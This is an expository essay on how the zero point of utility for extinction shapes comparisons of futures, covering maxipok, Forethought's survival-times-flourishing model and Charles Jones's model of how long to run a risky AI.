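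A future's score is easier to judge as a gamble between extinction, at 0, and a best feasible future, at 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. Anyone who scores it below 0.5 must prefer a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction. On some moral views, its score is far lower than that. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would be worth only one 20-billionth of a best feasible future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Life in such a civilisation could still be wonderful. The low score means only that, on this view, a very small chance of a best feasible future would be worth a very large risk of extinction.

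These numbers are comparable only if the future assigned 1 stays the same. If "best feasible" meant the best future that seemed possible at the time, a reform that improved every outcome would also raise the standard, so a future could improve without its score changing. Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid this by using the term for a fixed standard.

In the *Better Futures* series, which includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) also describes a takeover by misaligned AI as a roughly "zero-value" future. Once extinction (at zero) and the best feasible future have fixed the scale, this description is a claim that such a takeover would be about as bad as extinction, rather than just a label.

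### Outcomes worse than extinction

Extinction is the bottom of this scale only if no outcome under consideration is worse. Futures full of suffering would be worse, and some writers doubt that even the future we should expect is better than extinction. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes the philosopher David Benatar's view that it would be better if there were no more people. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, scored the arguments for and against human expansion into space and combined the scores in several ways. The total was negative about 70% of the time, although Anthis warns against taking such estimates very seriously.

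If a future W is worse than extinction, no gamble between extinction and the best feasible future is as bad as W, so the method above gives it no number. The gamble has to be turned round. Let q be the probability at which extinction for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with chance q of the best feasible future and W otherwise. Then q·1 + (1 − q)·v(W) = 0, which gives

v(W) = −q/(1 − q)

In an example from Forethought, two moral views both give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, but one gives the worst feasible future −1 and the other gives it −10,000. On the first view, extinction is as good as a coin toss between the best and worst futures. On the second, it is as good as a gamble with a 1 in 10,001 chance of the worst future and a 10,000 in 10,001 chance of the best.

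The alternative is a new scale with the worst feasible future at 0 and the best at 1. Extinction then has a utility of 0.5 on the first view and 0.9999 on the second. A utility of 0.9999 represents the same view as a utility of 0 did on the old scale, which is that the gap between extinction and the best future is tiny compared with the gap between extinction and the worst.

Anthis notes that some futures may count as good or bad depending on where one puts the zero of value. One example is a universe filled with minds that have muzak and potatoes but are slightly bored. If extinction is at 0, whether that universe has positive or negative value depends on whether it is better or worse than extinction.

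### Comparisons with the present and with an empty world

Analysts often record the effects of a policy as changes from the present, so "no change" gets 0. If they also give extinction 0, they are treating it as no worse than the present continuing. Every gamble between the two is then as good as the present, whatever the odds. Someone with these preferences would pay nothing to reduce the risk of extinction from 10% to 1%, because the payment would be a small loss and the lower risk would be worth nothing to them. Anyone who would pay for that reduction has to give extinction a negative number on this scale.

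Extinction is a different outcome from an empty world, meaning one that never contained anybody. To value humanity's survival, Mogensen compares worlds that share the actual past and differ in whether humans go extinct by a certain date. Whether history as a whole has been worthwhile is a separate question. Schopenhauer thought it had not been, and that it would have been better if the sun had produced as little life on Earth as on the moon. A person can rank extinction tomorrow well below survival, as a terrible loss, and still rank it well above the empty world.

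Extinction need not leave the world empty either. Mogensen observes that an engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare distantly related animals. Anthis also points to alien civilisations, and to AI systems that might kill humanity and then expand through space. Someone who equates extinction with an empty future must either believe that all of this has no value on balance or define extinction so that none of it remains.

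The comparison with an empty world can matter even when every available option has the same past. Mogensen considers an agent whose utility is an S-shaped function of the total moral value of the world, and suggests that the curve would naturally change from convex to concave at the value of the "null world", which contains nothing good or bad. The agent would then seek risk among worlds worse than the null world and avoid it among better ones. Setting the value of extinction at that point would therefore affect which gambles the agent accepts.

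### No difference made to the world

Some moral views value only the difference humanity makes to the universe, up to some limit. Extinction gets 0 on these views because humanity then adds nothing further. Forethought explains that such views ignore how many other domains like humanity's exist.

This can change which risks are acceptable. Suppose a contribution of x units has a value of x/(1 + x), which never reaches 1. One unit for certain is worth 0.5, while an even chance of three units or extinction is worth 0.5·0.75 = 0.375, so the certain unit is better. Suppose instead that the formula applies to the whole universe, where other civilisations already supply 1,000 units. One more unit then raises the total value by about 1.0 millionth, while an even chance of three more raises it by about 1.5 millionths on average, so the gamble is better. A speaker who means "no difference" must therefore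 hold that the existence of distant civilisations has no bearing on which risks of extinction are acceptable. If value rose in proportion to the number of units, both methods would favour the gamble, and the choice of what zero stands for would not affect the decision.

The difference extinction makes also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a slightly less severe catastrophe, after which the last survivors would soon have died anyway, extinction seems to make almost no difference. Mogensen compares this with a pedestrian killed by a bus. Her death was a great loss, even though she might have died of her injuries a few weeks later if the collision had been a little weaker. The philosopher Jeff McMahan's solution is to imagine that the collision never happened. Mogensen proposes imagining that the cause of extinction never happened either, while changing as little as possible of the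 history before it.

### Minus infinity

People who think extinction is incomparably bad may want to give it a utility of minus infinity. No change of scale (positive affine transformation) can turn that utility into 0, because multiplying minus infinity by a positive number and adding a finite constant still gives minus infinity.

Assigning minus infinity to extinction also violates continuity, as does any refusal to trade a chance of extinction for an ordinary gain. Continuity requires that some gamble between extinction and a slightly improved present be exactly as good as the present. No such gamble exists if extinction has a utility of minus infinity, because any chance of extinction then makes a gamble infinitely worse than the present.

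If extinction has a utility of minus infinity, a policy with a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction and a policy with a 99% risk both have an expected utility of minus infinity, so they rank equally. Any policy with no risk ranks above both, even if it guarantees a miserable life for everyone. But there may be no such policy, because even if humanity survives this century, there is still some chance of extinction in the next. Every option would then have an expected utility of minus infinity.

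A lexical ranking avoids these ties. It ranks options by their probability of extinction, lowest first, and other considerations matter only when those probabilities are equal. The policy with a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction therefore ranks above the policy with a 99% risk. But it would also rank above a policy that ended poverty and carried a risk of 1.001 in a billion.

### Can any risk of disaster be unacceptable?

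The usual reply to this kind of absolute priority is that people regularly accept tiny risks of death for small gains, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of crossing the street for $10. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005), in *Value and Unacceptable Risk*, answer that such examples show at most that taking these risks can be reasonable. To defend continuity as a requirement of rationality, one would have to show that refusing them is unreasonable.

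Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also consider repeated refusals. Someone who turns down $1 a million times, each time to avoid a one in 10¹⁵ chance of disaster, gives up $1 million to avoid a total risk of about one in a billion. They reply that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a general policy of refusing is not. This reply is weaker for a government, which makes decisions about laboratories and weapons often enough that they amount to a policy.

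Another argument builds a disaster out of small losses. The philosopher Larry Temkin imagined a series of incomes that falls from over $1 million a year to nothing in steps of one dollar. It seems reasonable to accept some risk of losing one more dollar for a good enough chance of gaining one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz found that Temkin's proof assumed expected utility theory and therefore continuity itself, so they supplied a better one. Take five outcomes from best to worst, a to e, and suppose that each of the middle three is exactly as good as some gamble between its neighbours:

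- b is as good as a chance p of a, with c otherwise.
- c is as good as a chance p′ of b, with d otherwise.
- d is as good as a chance p″ of c, with e otherwise.

We can replace d in the gamble for c with d's equivalent gamble, and then replace c in the gamble for b in the same way. The result is a compound gamble that is exactly as good as b and leads directly to e with probability (1 − p)(1 − p′)(1 − p″). If p, p′ and p″ are all 0.9, this probability is one in a thousand. The best outcome is a, which is only slightly better than b, so the agent accepts a risk of disaster for a small improvement. The same steps work for a series of any length.

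The proof assumes that equal goodness is transitive and that replacing a prize with an equally good one leaves a gamble equally good. The second assumption is controversial, but rejecting it may not be enough to avoid the conflict, because Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, derives a similar one from transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that the assumption about small steps is the one to give up.

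A defender of absolute priority must then find a step where that assumption fails. The extinction case has a candidate for such a step, which the income case lacks. If each disaster in a series kills one more person than the last, at some point too few people survive for humanity to recover. But nobody knows where that point is, so many of the smaller disasters also carry some chance of eventual extinction. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it makes those disasters infinitely bad too.

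### Jeffrey's zero

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory in which zero usually has a particular meaning, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains it with the proposition "I have a refreshing swim with friends". This proposition can be true in different ways, since the swimmer may or may not get cramp, and with cramp may or may not drown. Its desirability, which is Jeffrey's term for utility, is the average over these possibilities, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each is if the swim takes place. For two propositions that cannot both be true,

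U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Every proposition can be divided further in this way, so the theory has no final outcomes. The agent also never has to consider artificial gambles, such as one where a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather.

A tautology, such as "humanity goes extinct or it does not", is true whatever happens. Its desirability is the expected utility given the agent's current beliefs, which Broome sets to 0 as a "convenient normalization". A proposition is then good news if its desirability is positive and bad news if negative.

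If a tautology has a desirability of 0, extinction can have a desirability of 0 only if survival does too. Call extinction E and survival S. Because "E or S" is a tautology, P(E)·U(E) + P(S)·U(S) = 0. If U(E) is 0 and survival has a nonzero probability, U(S) must also be 0, so reducing the risk of extinction is worth nothing.

An agent who thinks survival is better must give extinction a negative number, and its size depends on how likely she thinks extinction is. Suppose the gap between survival and extinction is 10. If she gives extinction a 10% probability, survival gets 1 and extinction gets −9. If she comes to think the probability is 50%, the numbers become 5 and −5. Extinction is still as bad compared with survival, but the zero has fallen with her expectations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, writing about how desirabilities change when an agent learns something, warns against drawing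 substantive conclusions from the choice of a scale.

Jeffrey's theory also allows more changes of scale than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. With the tautology kept at 0, Bolker's uniqueness theorem allows any transformation of the form

U′(A) = a·U(A) / [c·U(A) + 1]

P′(A) = P(A)·[c·U(A) + 1]

where a is positive and c·U(A) + 1 is positive for every proposition. The probabilities change together with the desirabilities. The table shows an example with a = 1 and c = 0.1.

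| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.20 | −4 | 0.12 | −6.67 |
| Stagnation | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Flourishing | 0.40 | 2 | 0.48 | 1.67 |

Both versions represent the same preferences, because they rank all propositions in the same order. But ratios of differences are no longer fixed. On a scale with extinction at 0 and flourishing at 1, stagnation would be at 0.67 in the first version and 0.8 in the second. In both, the agent is indifferent between stagnation and "extinction or flourishing". She may think the latter carries a one-in-three chance of extinction, or that the chance is one in five and extinction is worse, and we cannot determine which from her preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill can assign a single value to stagnation because they use gambles with stipulated probabilities, which Jeffrey's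 theory does not use.

If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c has to be 0, since any other value would make c·U(A) + 1 negative for some proposition. The probabilities are then fixed, and the desirabilities can be changed only by positive affine transformations. A desirability of minus infinity is still impossible. One of Bolker's axioms requires that if survival is better than extinction, "extinction or survival" lies strictly between them. But the desirability of "extinction or survival" is a probability-weighted average of the two, so if extinction were at minus infinity, the average would be too, and would be no better than extinction.

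## Giving every outcome in a class the same value

Humanity could die out painlessly tomorrow, over a century of famine, or peacefully after a billion good years. An analyst who assigns extinction a utility of 0 gives all three outcomes the same value. This erases the differences between them, whereas adding a constant to the utility of every outcome in the class would preserve those differences. Erasing them can change a decision even when every option carries the same risk of extinction.

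### The average inside the class

Let m(a) be the average utility of the outcomes in class E under option a, weighted by how likely each one is if the result falls in E. If an analyst replaces all of these utilities with a single number c, the expected utility of a changes by P(E|a)·[c − m(a)]. The gap between options a and b becomes

new gap = old gap + P(E|a)·[c − m(a)] − P(E|b)·[c − m(b)]

If the average utility within the class is the same number m under every option, the analyst can set c to m without changing any expected utility, even if the outcomes in the class differ widely. Setting c to any other value has the same effect as adding c − m to the utility of every outcome in the class.

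Using a single number for a class of outcomes can fail if the average value of those outcomes depends on the option chosen. Suppose two weapons programmes each carry a 10% risk of a war that kills everyone. Under programme A the war would kill people at once, and under programme B it would kill them through years of famine.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Value if humanity survives | 100 | 105 |
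| Average utility of extinction | 0 | −200 |
| Expected utility | 90 | 74.5 |
| Expected utility with every extinction at 0 | 90 | 94.5 |

Programme A is better by 15.5, but programme B appears better by 4.5 if every extinction is given a value of 0. Any other common value would give the same 4.5 difference, because the two programmes carry equal risks of extinction.

If the risks differ, some value of c gives the right gap between two options, but that value may not match any real outcome. If programme B had a 20% risk of war, c would have to be −400, which is twice as bad as the famine. A third programme would usually need a different value.

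### Extinctions of unequal value

OscarD raised this problem in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and finm's forum summary of *No Easy Eutopia*. OscarD called the stipulation that extinction has a value of 0 underspecified, because a violent and painful extinction would be negative and one that came after a million pleasant years should be positive. MacAskill agreed that the essay should at least have said "near-term extinction", and that an outcome worth exactly 0 would have to be very specific. OscarD suggested one in which everyone painlessly ceases to exist tomorrow.

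The summary and the essay use extinction at different times as their reference point. The summary defines "twice as good" by a coin toss between a future and extinction "in a few hundred years", whereas Forethought uses near-term extinction in the essay. Someone who thinks nearly all value lies in the distant future can ignore this difference, but for someone who cares mainly about people now alive and their grandchildren, the centuries in between may contain most of the value.

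The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will go extinct eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe. A class defined as extinction at any date would therefore include every possible future, and giving it a value of 0 would make every option score 0. Greaves narrows the class to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

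This wording also allows for successors. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical species, *Gedanken experimentus*, that descends from humans and is better than them by uncontroversial standards. Its arrival would end *Homo sapiens*, but few people would call that a catastrophe. Greaves adds that even a takeover by non-sentient AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI later created many beings with very good lives.

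Successors could also appear without human help. In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell think other animals' descendants would probably build a civilisation if humans alone died out. Suppose the chance is 60%, and such a civilisation would on average be as good as ours. If a dead Earth is worth 0 and human survival is worth 1, the future after a pandemic that killed only humans would have an expected value of 0.6. A government should then accept a 2% risk of that pandemic to remove a 1% risk of something that sterilised the planet, because the expected loss falls from 0.01 to 0.008. If it gave both extinctions a value of 0, it would refuse this trade.

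Greaves uses one kind of extinction, immediate and painless, as a benchmark. The "value of the future of humanity" is the value that would be lost if humanity went extinct in this way. This is a difference between two values, so it doesn't depend on where zero is set. Other kinds of extinction can have values above or below the benchmark.

### Maxipok

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule that gives every outcome one of two values. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) offers a rationale for it. The paper argues that the accessible universe could support a vast number of happy lives, and that standard utilitarians should care more about whether humanity ever colonises it than about how soon. If the colonies could flourish for ten billion years, a year's delay would lose about one ten-billionth of their value, so even a tiny increase in the probability of colonisation would make up for it.

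Maxipok, a rule Bostrom named in 2002, is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either premature extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a global tyranny that never ends. An agent who always follows maxipok has a utility function with a value of 1 for every OK outcome and 0 for every catastrophe, since expected utility is then the probability of an OK outcome. Values of 50 and −3 would produce the same choices, because maxipok only requires that all OK outcomes have the same value and all catastrophes have the same lower value.

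The choice of threshold therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a catastrophe is any outcome that loses at least 90% of the value of the best future. Maxipok would then favour a 51% chance of a future worth 0.11 over a 50% chance of the best future, worth 1, even if both options otherwise lead to extinction, worth 0. The first option has an expected value of 0.056, and the second has an expected value of 0.5.

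Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that Bostrom's argument supports improving humanity's long-term potential in general, which many actions might do without reducing existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives an example in which maxipok leads to the worse choice. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Maxipok favours the world government. But if extinction has a value of 0 and the freer future has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.95 with the government and 0.99 without it.

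The 5% has to be measured from a zero point. If 0 stood for a surviving future in which good and bad cancel out, extinction could be worth less than 0. The world government would become the better choice if extinction were worth less than −4, because a 1% chance of losing more than 5 outweighs a certain loss of 0.05.

To see what maxipok leaves out, compare an action x with a baseline b in which one simply wastes the time or money. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe, K the average value if humanity avoids it, and C the average value if it does not. The change in expected value is

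(Pₓ − P_b)·(K_b − C_b) + Pₓ·(Kₓ − K_b) + (1 − Pₓ)·(Cₓ − C_b)

MacAskill and Assadi set C to 0, which removes the last term. They call the remaining two terms "existential impact" and "trajectory impact". For the world government, these are 0.01 and −0.05. Maxipok counts only the existential impact. It picks the best option whenever K and C are the same for every option and K is greater than C.

### Is survival all or nothing?

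Bostrom defends this by arguing that likely futures may fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. He suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi call the two-group view Dichotomy and reply that an immortal dictator of a stable world regime might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it, so the regime could have almost any value.

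Dichotomy would also follow if value had a low upper limit that most surviving civilisations came close to. But a limit on how good a future can be does not imply a limit on how bad it can be. A solar system full of excruciating suffering seems about ten times worse if ten times as many beings suffer in it, so futures with survivors could still be far worse than extinction. Dichotomy could also hold if the best use of resources were so much better than the others that any future without it was worth almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but think that groups with different values may divide up space. The value of the future would then depend on how much each group held, and a slightly larger share for groups with better values would improve it without averting a catastrophe.

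A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, thought dividing up space could support maxipok instead. With a vast number of groups, the differences between territories would average out, and the total would be hard to influence. This is a good reply, because maxipok only requires that the average value of surviving futures be the same whatever we do, even if those futures differ from one another.

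The average would also stay the same if the effects of every event short of extinction eventually disappeared. MacAskill and Assadi answer that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against stored backups. Settlers might also be able to defend a star system against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space could be permanent. If the effects of even tyrannies did eventually disappear, the argument would support only the narrower rule of maximising the chance that civilisation survives.

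Other commenters defended maxipok as a heuristic, to be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics. One suggested that most permanent changes for the worse would leave less than 10% of the value otherwise achievable, and would therefore count as catastrophes. Another observed that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values to make permanent. These are reasons to use the rule when K is hard to estimate or agree on, but not when a government knows that one option will make every surviving future 5% worse.

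### Survival multiplied by flourishing

In *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, Forethought keeps a single value for catastrophes but lets the value of survival vary. Value here means the difference that Earth-originating intelligent life makes to the universe, with extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. The derivation has four steps:

- The expected value of the future is the probability of surviving this century times the expected value given survival, plus the probability of not surviving times the expected value given extinction. Extinction is at 0, so the second product disappears.
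- Humanity might survive this century and die out later. If almost all value lies in the distant future, these outcomes are also worth roughly 0.
- If no action changes the chance of surviving the later centuries, that chance multiplies the value of every option equally. Dividing by it changes no ranking.
- A takeover by misaligned AI is unlikely to be worth exactly 0, so "not surviving" is widened to include anything that locks in a future within 0.1 percentage points of 0.

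The result is

value ≈ S·F

where S, for "Surviving", is the probability of avoiding such a lock-in this century, and F, for "Flourishing", is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it both this century and later.

The rounding in the last step hardly affects the total, but it can matter when we compare actions. Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so the total is 0.08. Raising the average value of the near-zero futures from 0 to 0.001 would add 0.2·0.001 = 0.0002. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1%, from 20% to 19.8%, would also add 0.0002. The two improvements are worth the same, but the first has no value in the model. MacAskill does think some people should work on improving futures in which humans have lost control.

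Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) uses the same values of S and F to compare the risk of catastrophe with the problem of non-flourishing. If humanity eliminated the risk of catastrophe, value would rise from 0.08 to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. If it instead made every surviving future as good as a best feasible one, value would rise from 0.08 to 0.8, a gain of 0.72. Non-flourishing is therefore 36 times as large a problem. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

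The ratio varies widely with the estimates of S and F. It is 1.9 when S is 0.65 and F is 0.5, and 9,801 when S is 0.99 and F is 0.01. The ratio compares only the sizes of the two problems. Forethought considers non-flourishing more neglected but also harder to make progress on, and concludes that the two problems deserve roughly comparable priority.

### Where extinction lies

Now let extinction have a value e, with a best feasible future still at 1 and 0 standing for a surviving future in which good and bad cancel out. The expected value of the future is S·F + (1 − S)·e. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe raises it to F, a gain of (1 − S)·(F − e). Perfecting every surviving future adds S·(1 − F), as before. The ratio of the two gains is

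S·(1 − F) / [(1 − S)·(F − e)]

The table keeps S at 0.8 and F at 0.1. Its last column shows the ratio of the gain from raising F by one percentage point to the gain from raising S by the same amount, which is S/(F − e).

| Extinction value e | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting survival | Ratio | Ratio per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 72 | 16 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 | 8 |
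| −1 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 3.3 | 0.73 |
| −3.5 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.22 |

If extinction is as far below a neutral future as the best future is above it, the ratio falls from 36 to about 3.3, and a percentage point of survival is worth more than a percentage point of flourishing. If extinction is slightly better than a neutral future, the ratio doubles from 36 to 72. As the value of extinction, e, approaches 0.1, the ratio grows without limit because the average surviving future is hardly better than extinction.

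Relabelling has no such effect. Rescaling the row with e at −1 so that extinction is at 0 and the best future is still at 1 moves the average surviving future from 0.1 to 0.55, but the ratio remains 3.3. Someone with this view can write "extinction = 0" as Forethought does, but must then put F at 55%. The argument for flourishing depends on how far the average surviving future is from extinction compared with how far it is from the best future.

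If extinction is set at 0, an F of 10% therefore means that the average surviving future is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. MacAskill and finm compare a gamble with these odds to their common-sense utopia. They find that intuition strongly favours the utopia, but they think this intuition is mistaken. A reader who trusts it and expects surviving futures to be about as good as the utopia should set F above 10%, which would make the ratio less than 36.

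### Which futures are saved?

The model gives one average value, F, to all surviving futures, but the futures that exist only because someone averted a catastrophe may be worse than average. Forethought gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, while a badly run one has an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If someone averts a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance the world is badly run, so the expected value of the future they save is only 0.95·1% + 0.05·19% = 1.9%.

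Forethought compares this with an average of 10% over the two kinds of world, which makes raising S about five times less valuable than it first appeared. But F is defined as the average given survival, and well-run worlds survive more often, so F is 12% and raising S is more than six times less valuable.

Its size also depends on e, the value of extinction. If e were −1, saving an average future would gain 1.12 and saving one of these worse futures would gain 1.019, only 9% less. On the other side, Forethought mentions that if computing power can yield far more capability than we now know, AI takeover is more likely, but the futures saved from it could also hold more value. Forethought finds this consideration less convincing but calls the matter debatable.

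### If aliens would settle space instead

Extinction might also leave room for someone else. Forethought thinks it about as likely as not that aliens would settle our region of space if no Earth-originating intelligent life did. Let f be the expected value of our future before we take aliens into account, and f* the value of a best feasible one. In our absence, aliens would use a fraction A of the resources we would have used. Forethought assumes that the two civilisations would split contested resources evenly, that they would put them to equally good use on average, and that value is proportional to resources. Humanity would then displace alien activity worth f·A/2, so

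F = (f − f·A/2) / (f* − f·A/2)

If f is 0.1, f* is 1 and A is 0.5, the displaced value is 0.025, F falls from 10% to 7.7%, and the ratio rises from 36 to 48. Raising the value of extinction from 0 to 0.025 in the formula with e would have the same effect on the ratio.

Aliens also complicate the class of near-zero futures. If an AI took over and filled space with worthless structures, it too would displace aliens, so Earth-originating life would have made the universe worse by 0.025. This is too far from 0 to count as a catastrophe under the 0.1-point definition, so preventing the takeover would be reclassified as work on flourishing. Forethought does not want to win the argument through this reclassification, so when comparing against work to prevent takeover, it proposes measuring value from a different baseline, in which non-sentient AIs take over, spread through space and pursue a valueless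 goal such as making paperclips.

If the AIs would also split contested resources evenly with the aliens, the existence of aliens does not lower F on this baseline, although Forethought says it does. Humanity and the AIs would each displace 0.025, so measuring from the takeover adds 0.025 back to both the average future and the best one, and F returns to 10%. An extinction that left space to the aliens would be worth 0.025, while the takeover would be worth 0. The ratio would be 36 if the whole 20% risk came from takeover and 48 if it all came from that kind of extinction.

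## Economic models that set the utility of death to zero

Economists who study growth usually compare consumption paths, which specify how much people consume each year. The value of a path is the sum of its yearly utilities, with later years discounted at some rate ρ. If a planner adds a constant ū to every year's utility, every path gains the same total (ū/ρ if the paths never end), so the best path stays the best. Growth models therefore usually leave the constant out.

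If some paths end in extinction, the constant ū affects the choice. Humanity gains ū in each year it survives and nothing after it dies out, so a larger ū favours safer paths.

The usual utility function in these models makes the problem worse. It is

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where c is consumption per person and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. (When γ is 1, economists use log c, the natural logarithm, instead.) If γ is above 1, utility is negative at every level of consumption. With γ = 2, for example, it is −1/c, which is −1 when c is 1 and −0.1 when c is 10, and it never reaches 0. This does no harm in a choice between growth paths, where only differences matter. But if the planner gives death a utility of 0, extinction is better than every possible life, however rich.

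### How long to run a dangerous AI

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, dealt with this by adding ū to the function. In his model, an advanced AI raises consumption at a rate g per year and carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. Society chooses the number of years T for which to use it. To keep the model simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), and the survivors then consume c₀·e^(gT) per person for ever. With N people and death at 0, expected utility is

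EU = e^(−δT)·(N/ρ)·u(c₀·e^(gT))

The factor N/ρ multiplies every option equally, so it has no effect on the best T. Using the AI slightly longer adds utility at the rate g·u′(c)·c, where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. It also loses utility at the rate δ·u(c), because everyone might die. The best stopping point is where these are equal:

v(c) = u(c)/[u′(c)·c] = g/δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts utility into goods, and dividing by c converts those goods into years of consumption. When γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises as people get richer, so society should use the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. If a year of life is already worth more than that, society should never use the AI.

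Jones calls setting the utility of death to zero "a free normalization", which is correct as long as ū is set to match. If death had a utility of d instead, u(c) in the formula for v(c) would become u(c) − d. Adding 5 to both the utility of death and ū would leave the best T unchanged, but adding 5 to ū alone would reduce it.

### The value of a statistical life

Jones finds ū using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay to avoid a small risk of death, divided by the size of the risk. If someone will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. Such payments are evidence about ū because they change the probability of death.

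Jones takes $10 million as the typical value of life for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, which makes each year worth $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With today's consumption c₀ set to 1, v(1) = 6, so ū must be 6 with log utility, 7 with γ = 2 and 6.5 with γ = 3.

If g is 10% and δ is 1%, society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 after only 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the risk is 4%. With γ = 3, society should use the AI for 2.4 years, at a risk of 2%. If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is 5, and society should never use the AI in any of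 the three cases. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration, and with log utility, moving from one to the other changes the answer from 40 years to never.

### What the constant does

The constant ū matters just as much. The table varies only ū, with log utility, a growth rate of 10% and a yearly risk of 1% throughout. Jones's case is the row where ū is 6.

| Constant ū | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Risk of extinction |
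|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 22,026-fold | 63% |
| 6 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 9 | 10 | 2.7-fold | 10% |
| 10 | 0 | None | 0% |

Planners with these four constants differ only in how much better they rate life today than death. If ū is 0, life today has a utility of log 1 = 0, the same as death, so the planner has nothing to lose at the start. If ū is 10, a year of life today is worth ten years of consumption, and the growth from AI does not justify even the first year of risk.

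A planner who omits ū will also get different answers in different units. If consumption is measured in thousands of dollars, today's level is 40, whose logarithm is 3.7, and the planner would use the AI for 63 years and accept a 47% risk of extinction. If it is measured in dollars, today's level is 40,000, whose logarithm is 10.6, and the planner would never use the AI. Changing the units adds a constant to the logarithm, which can change the decision unless the same constant is added to the utility of death.

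The evidence leaves ū quite uncertain. With log utility, a value of statistical life of $5 million would make a year of life worth about three years of consumption, and the planner would accept a 50% risk. At $15 million, the planner would accept a 6% risk.

Data on average Americans also fix the utility function at only one level of consumption, and its values at other levels depend on its assumed shape. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is zero at a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Anyone who consumes less counts as worse off than dead. Billions of people live on less, and there is little sign that they would rather be dead. Jones mentions a related objection by the economist Sherwin Rosen, that a year of life should never be worth less than the year's consumption. With γ = 2, the function breaks this rule when consumption is below about $11,400 a year. The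 function may still be reasonable for people near the US average, but it is a poor guide for a planner who acts for the whole world.

The same function implies that rich and poor people should disagree about whether and how long to use the AI. Someone with half the average US consumption would want to use it for about 11 years, accepting an 11% risk of extinction, while someone with twice the average would not want to use it at all.

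### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones also considers a one-time gamble. Society either continues with 2% growth or adopts an AI that raises growth permanently but may kill everyone on the day it is introduced. Society should adopt it if the risk is below

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

When death is set to 0, each utility measures how far an outcome is from death, so the ratio is meaningful. The table shows Jones's cut-offs. In the last column, the AI also halves the death rate from other causes, from 1% to 0.5% a year.

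| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little when γ is 2 because utility has an upper limit, ū. Life today has a utility of 6 and the limit is 7, so limitless wealth would add only a sixth to the value of being alive. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, this gain would justify a risk of up to one in seven. Once Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would bring half the benefit anyway, so the justified risk falls to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

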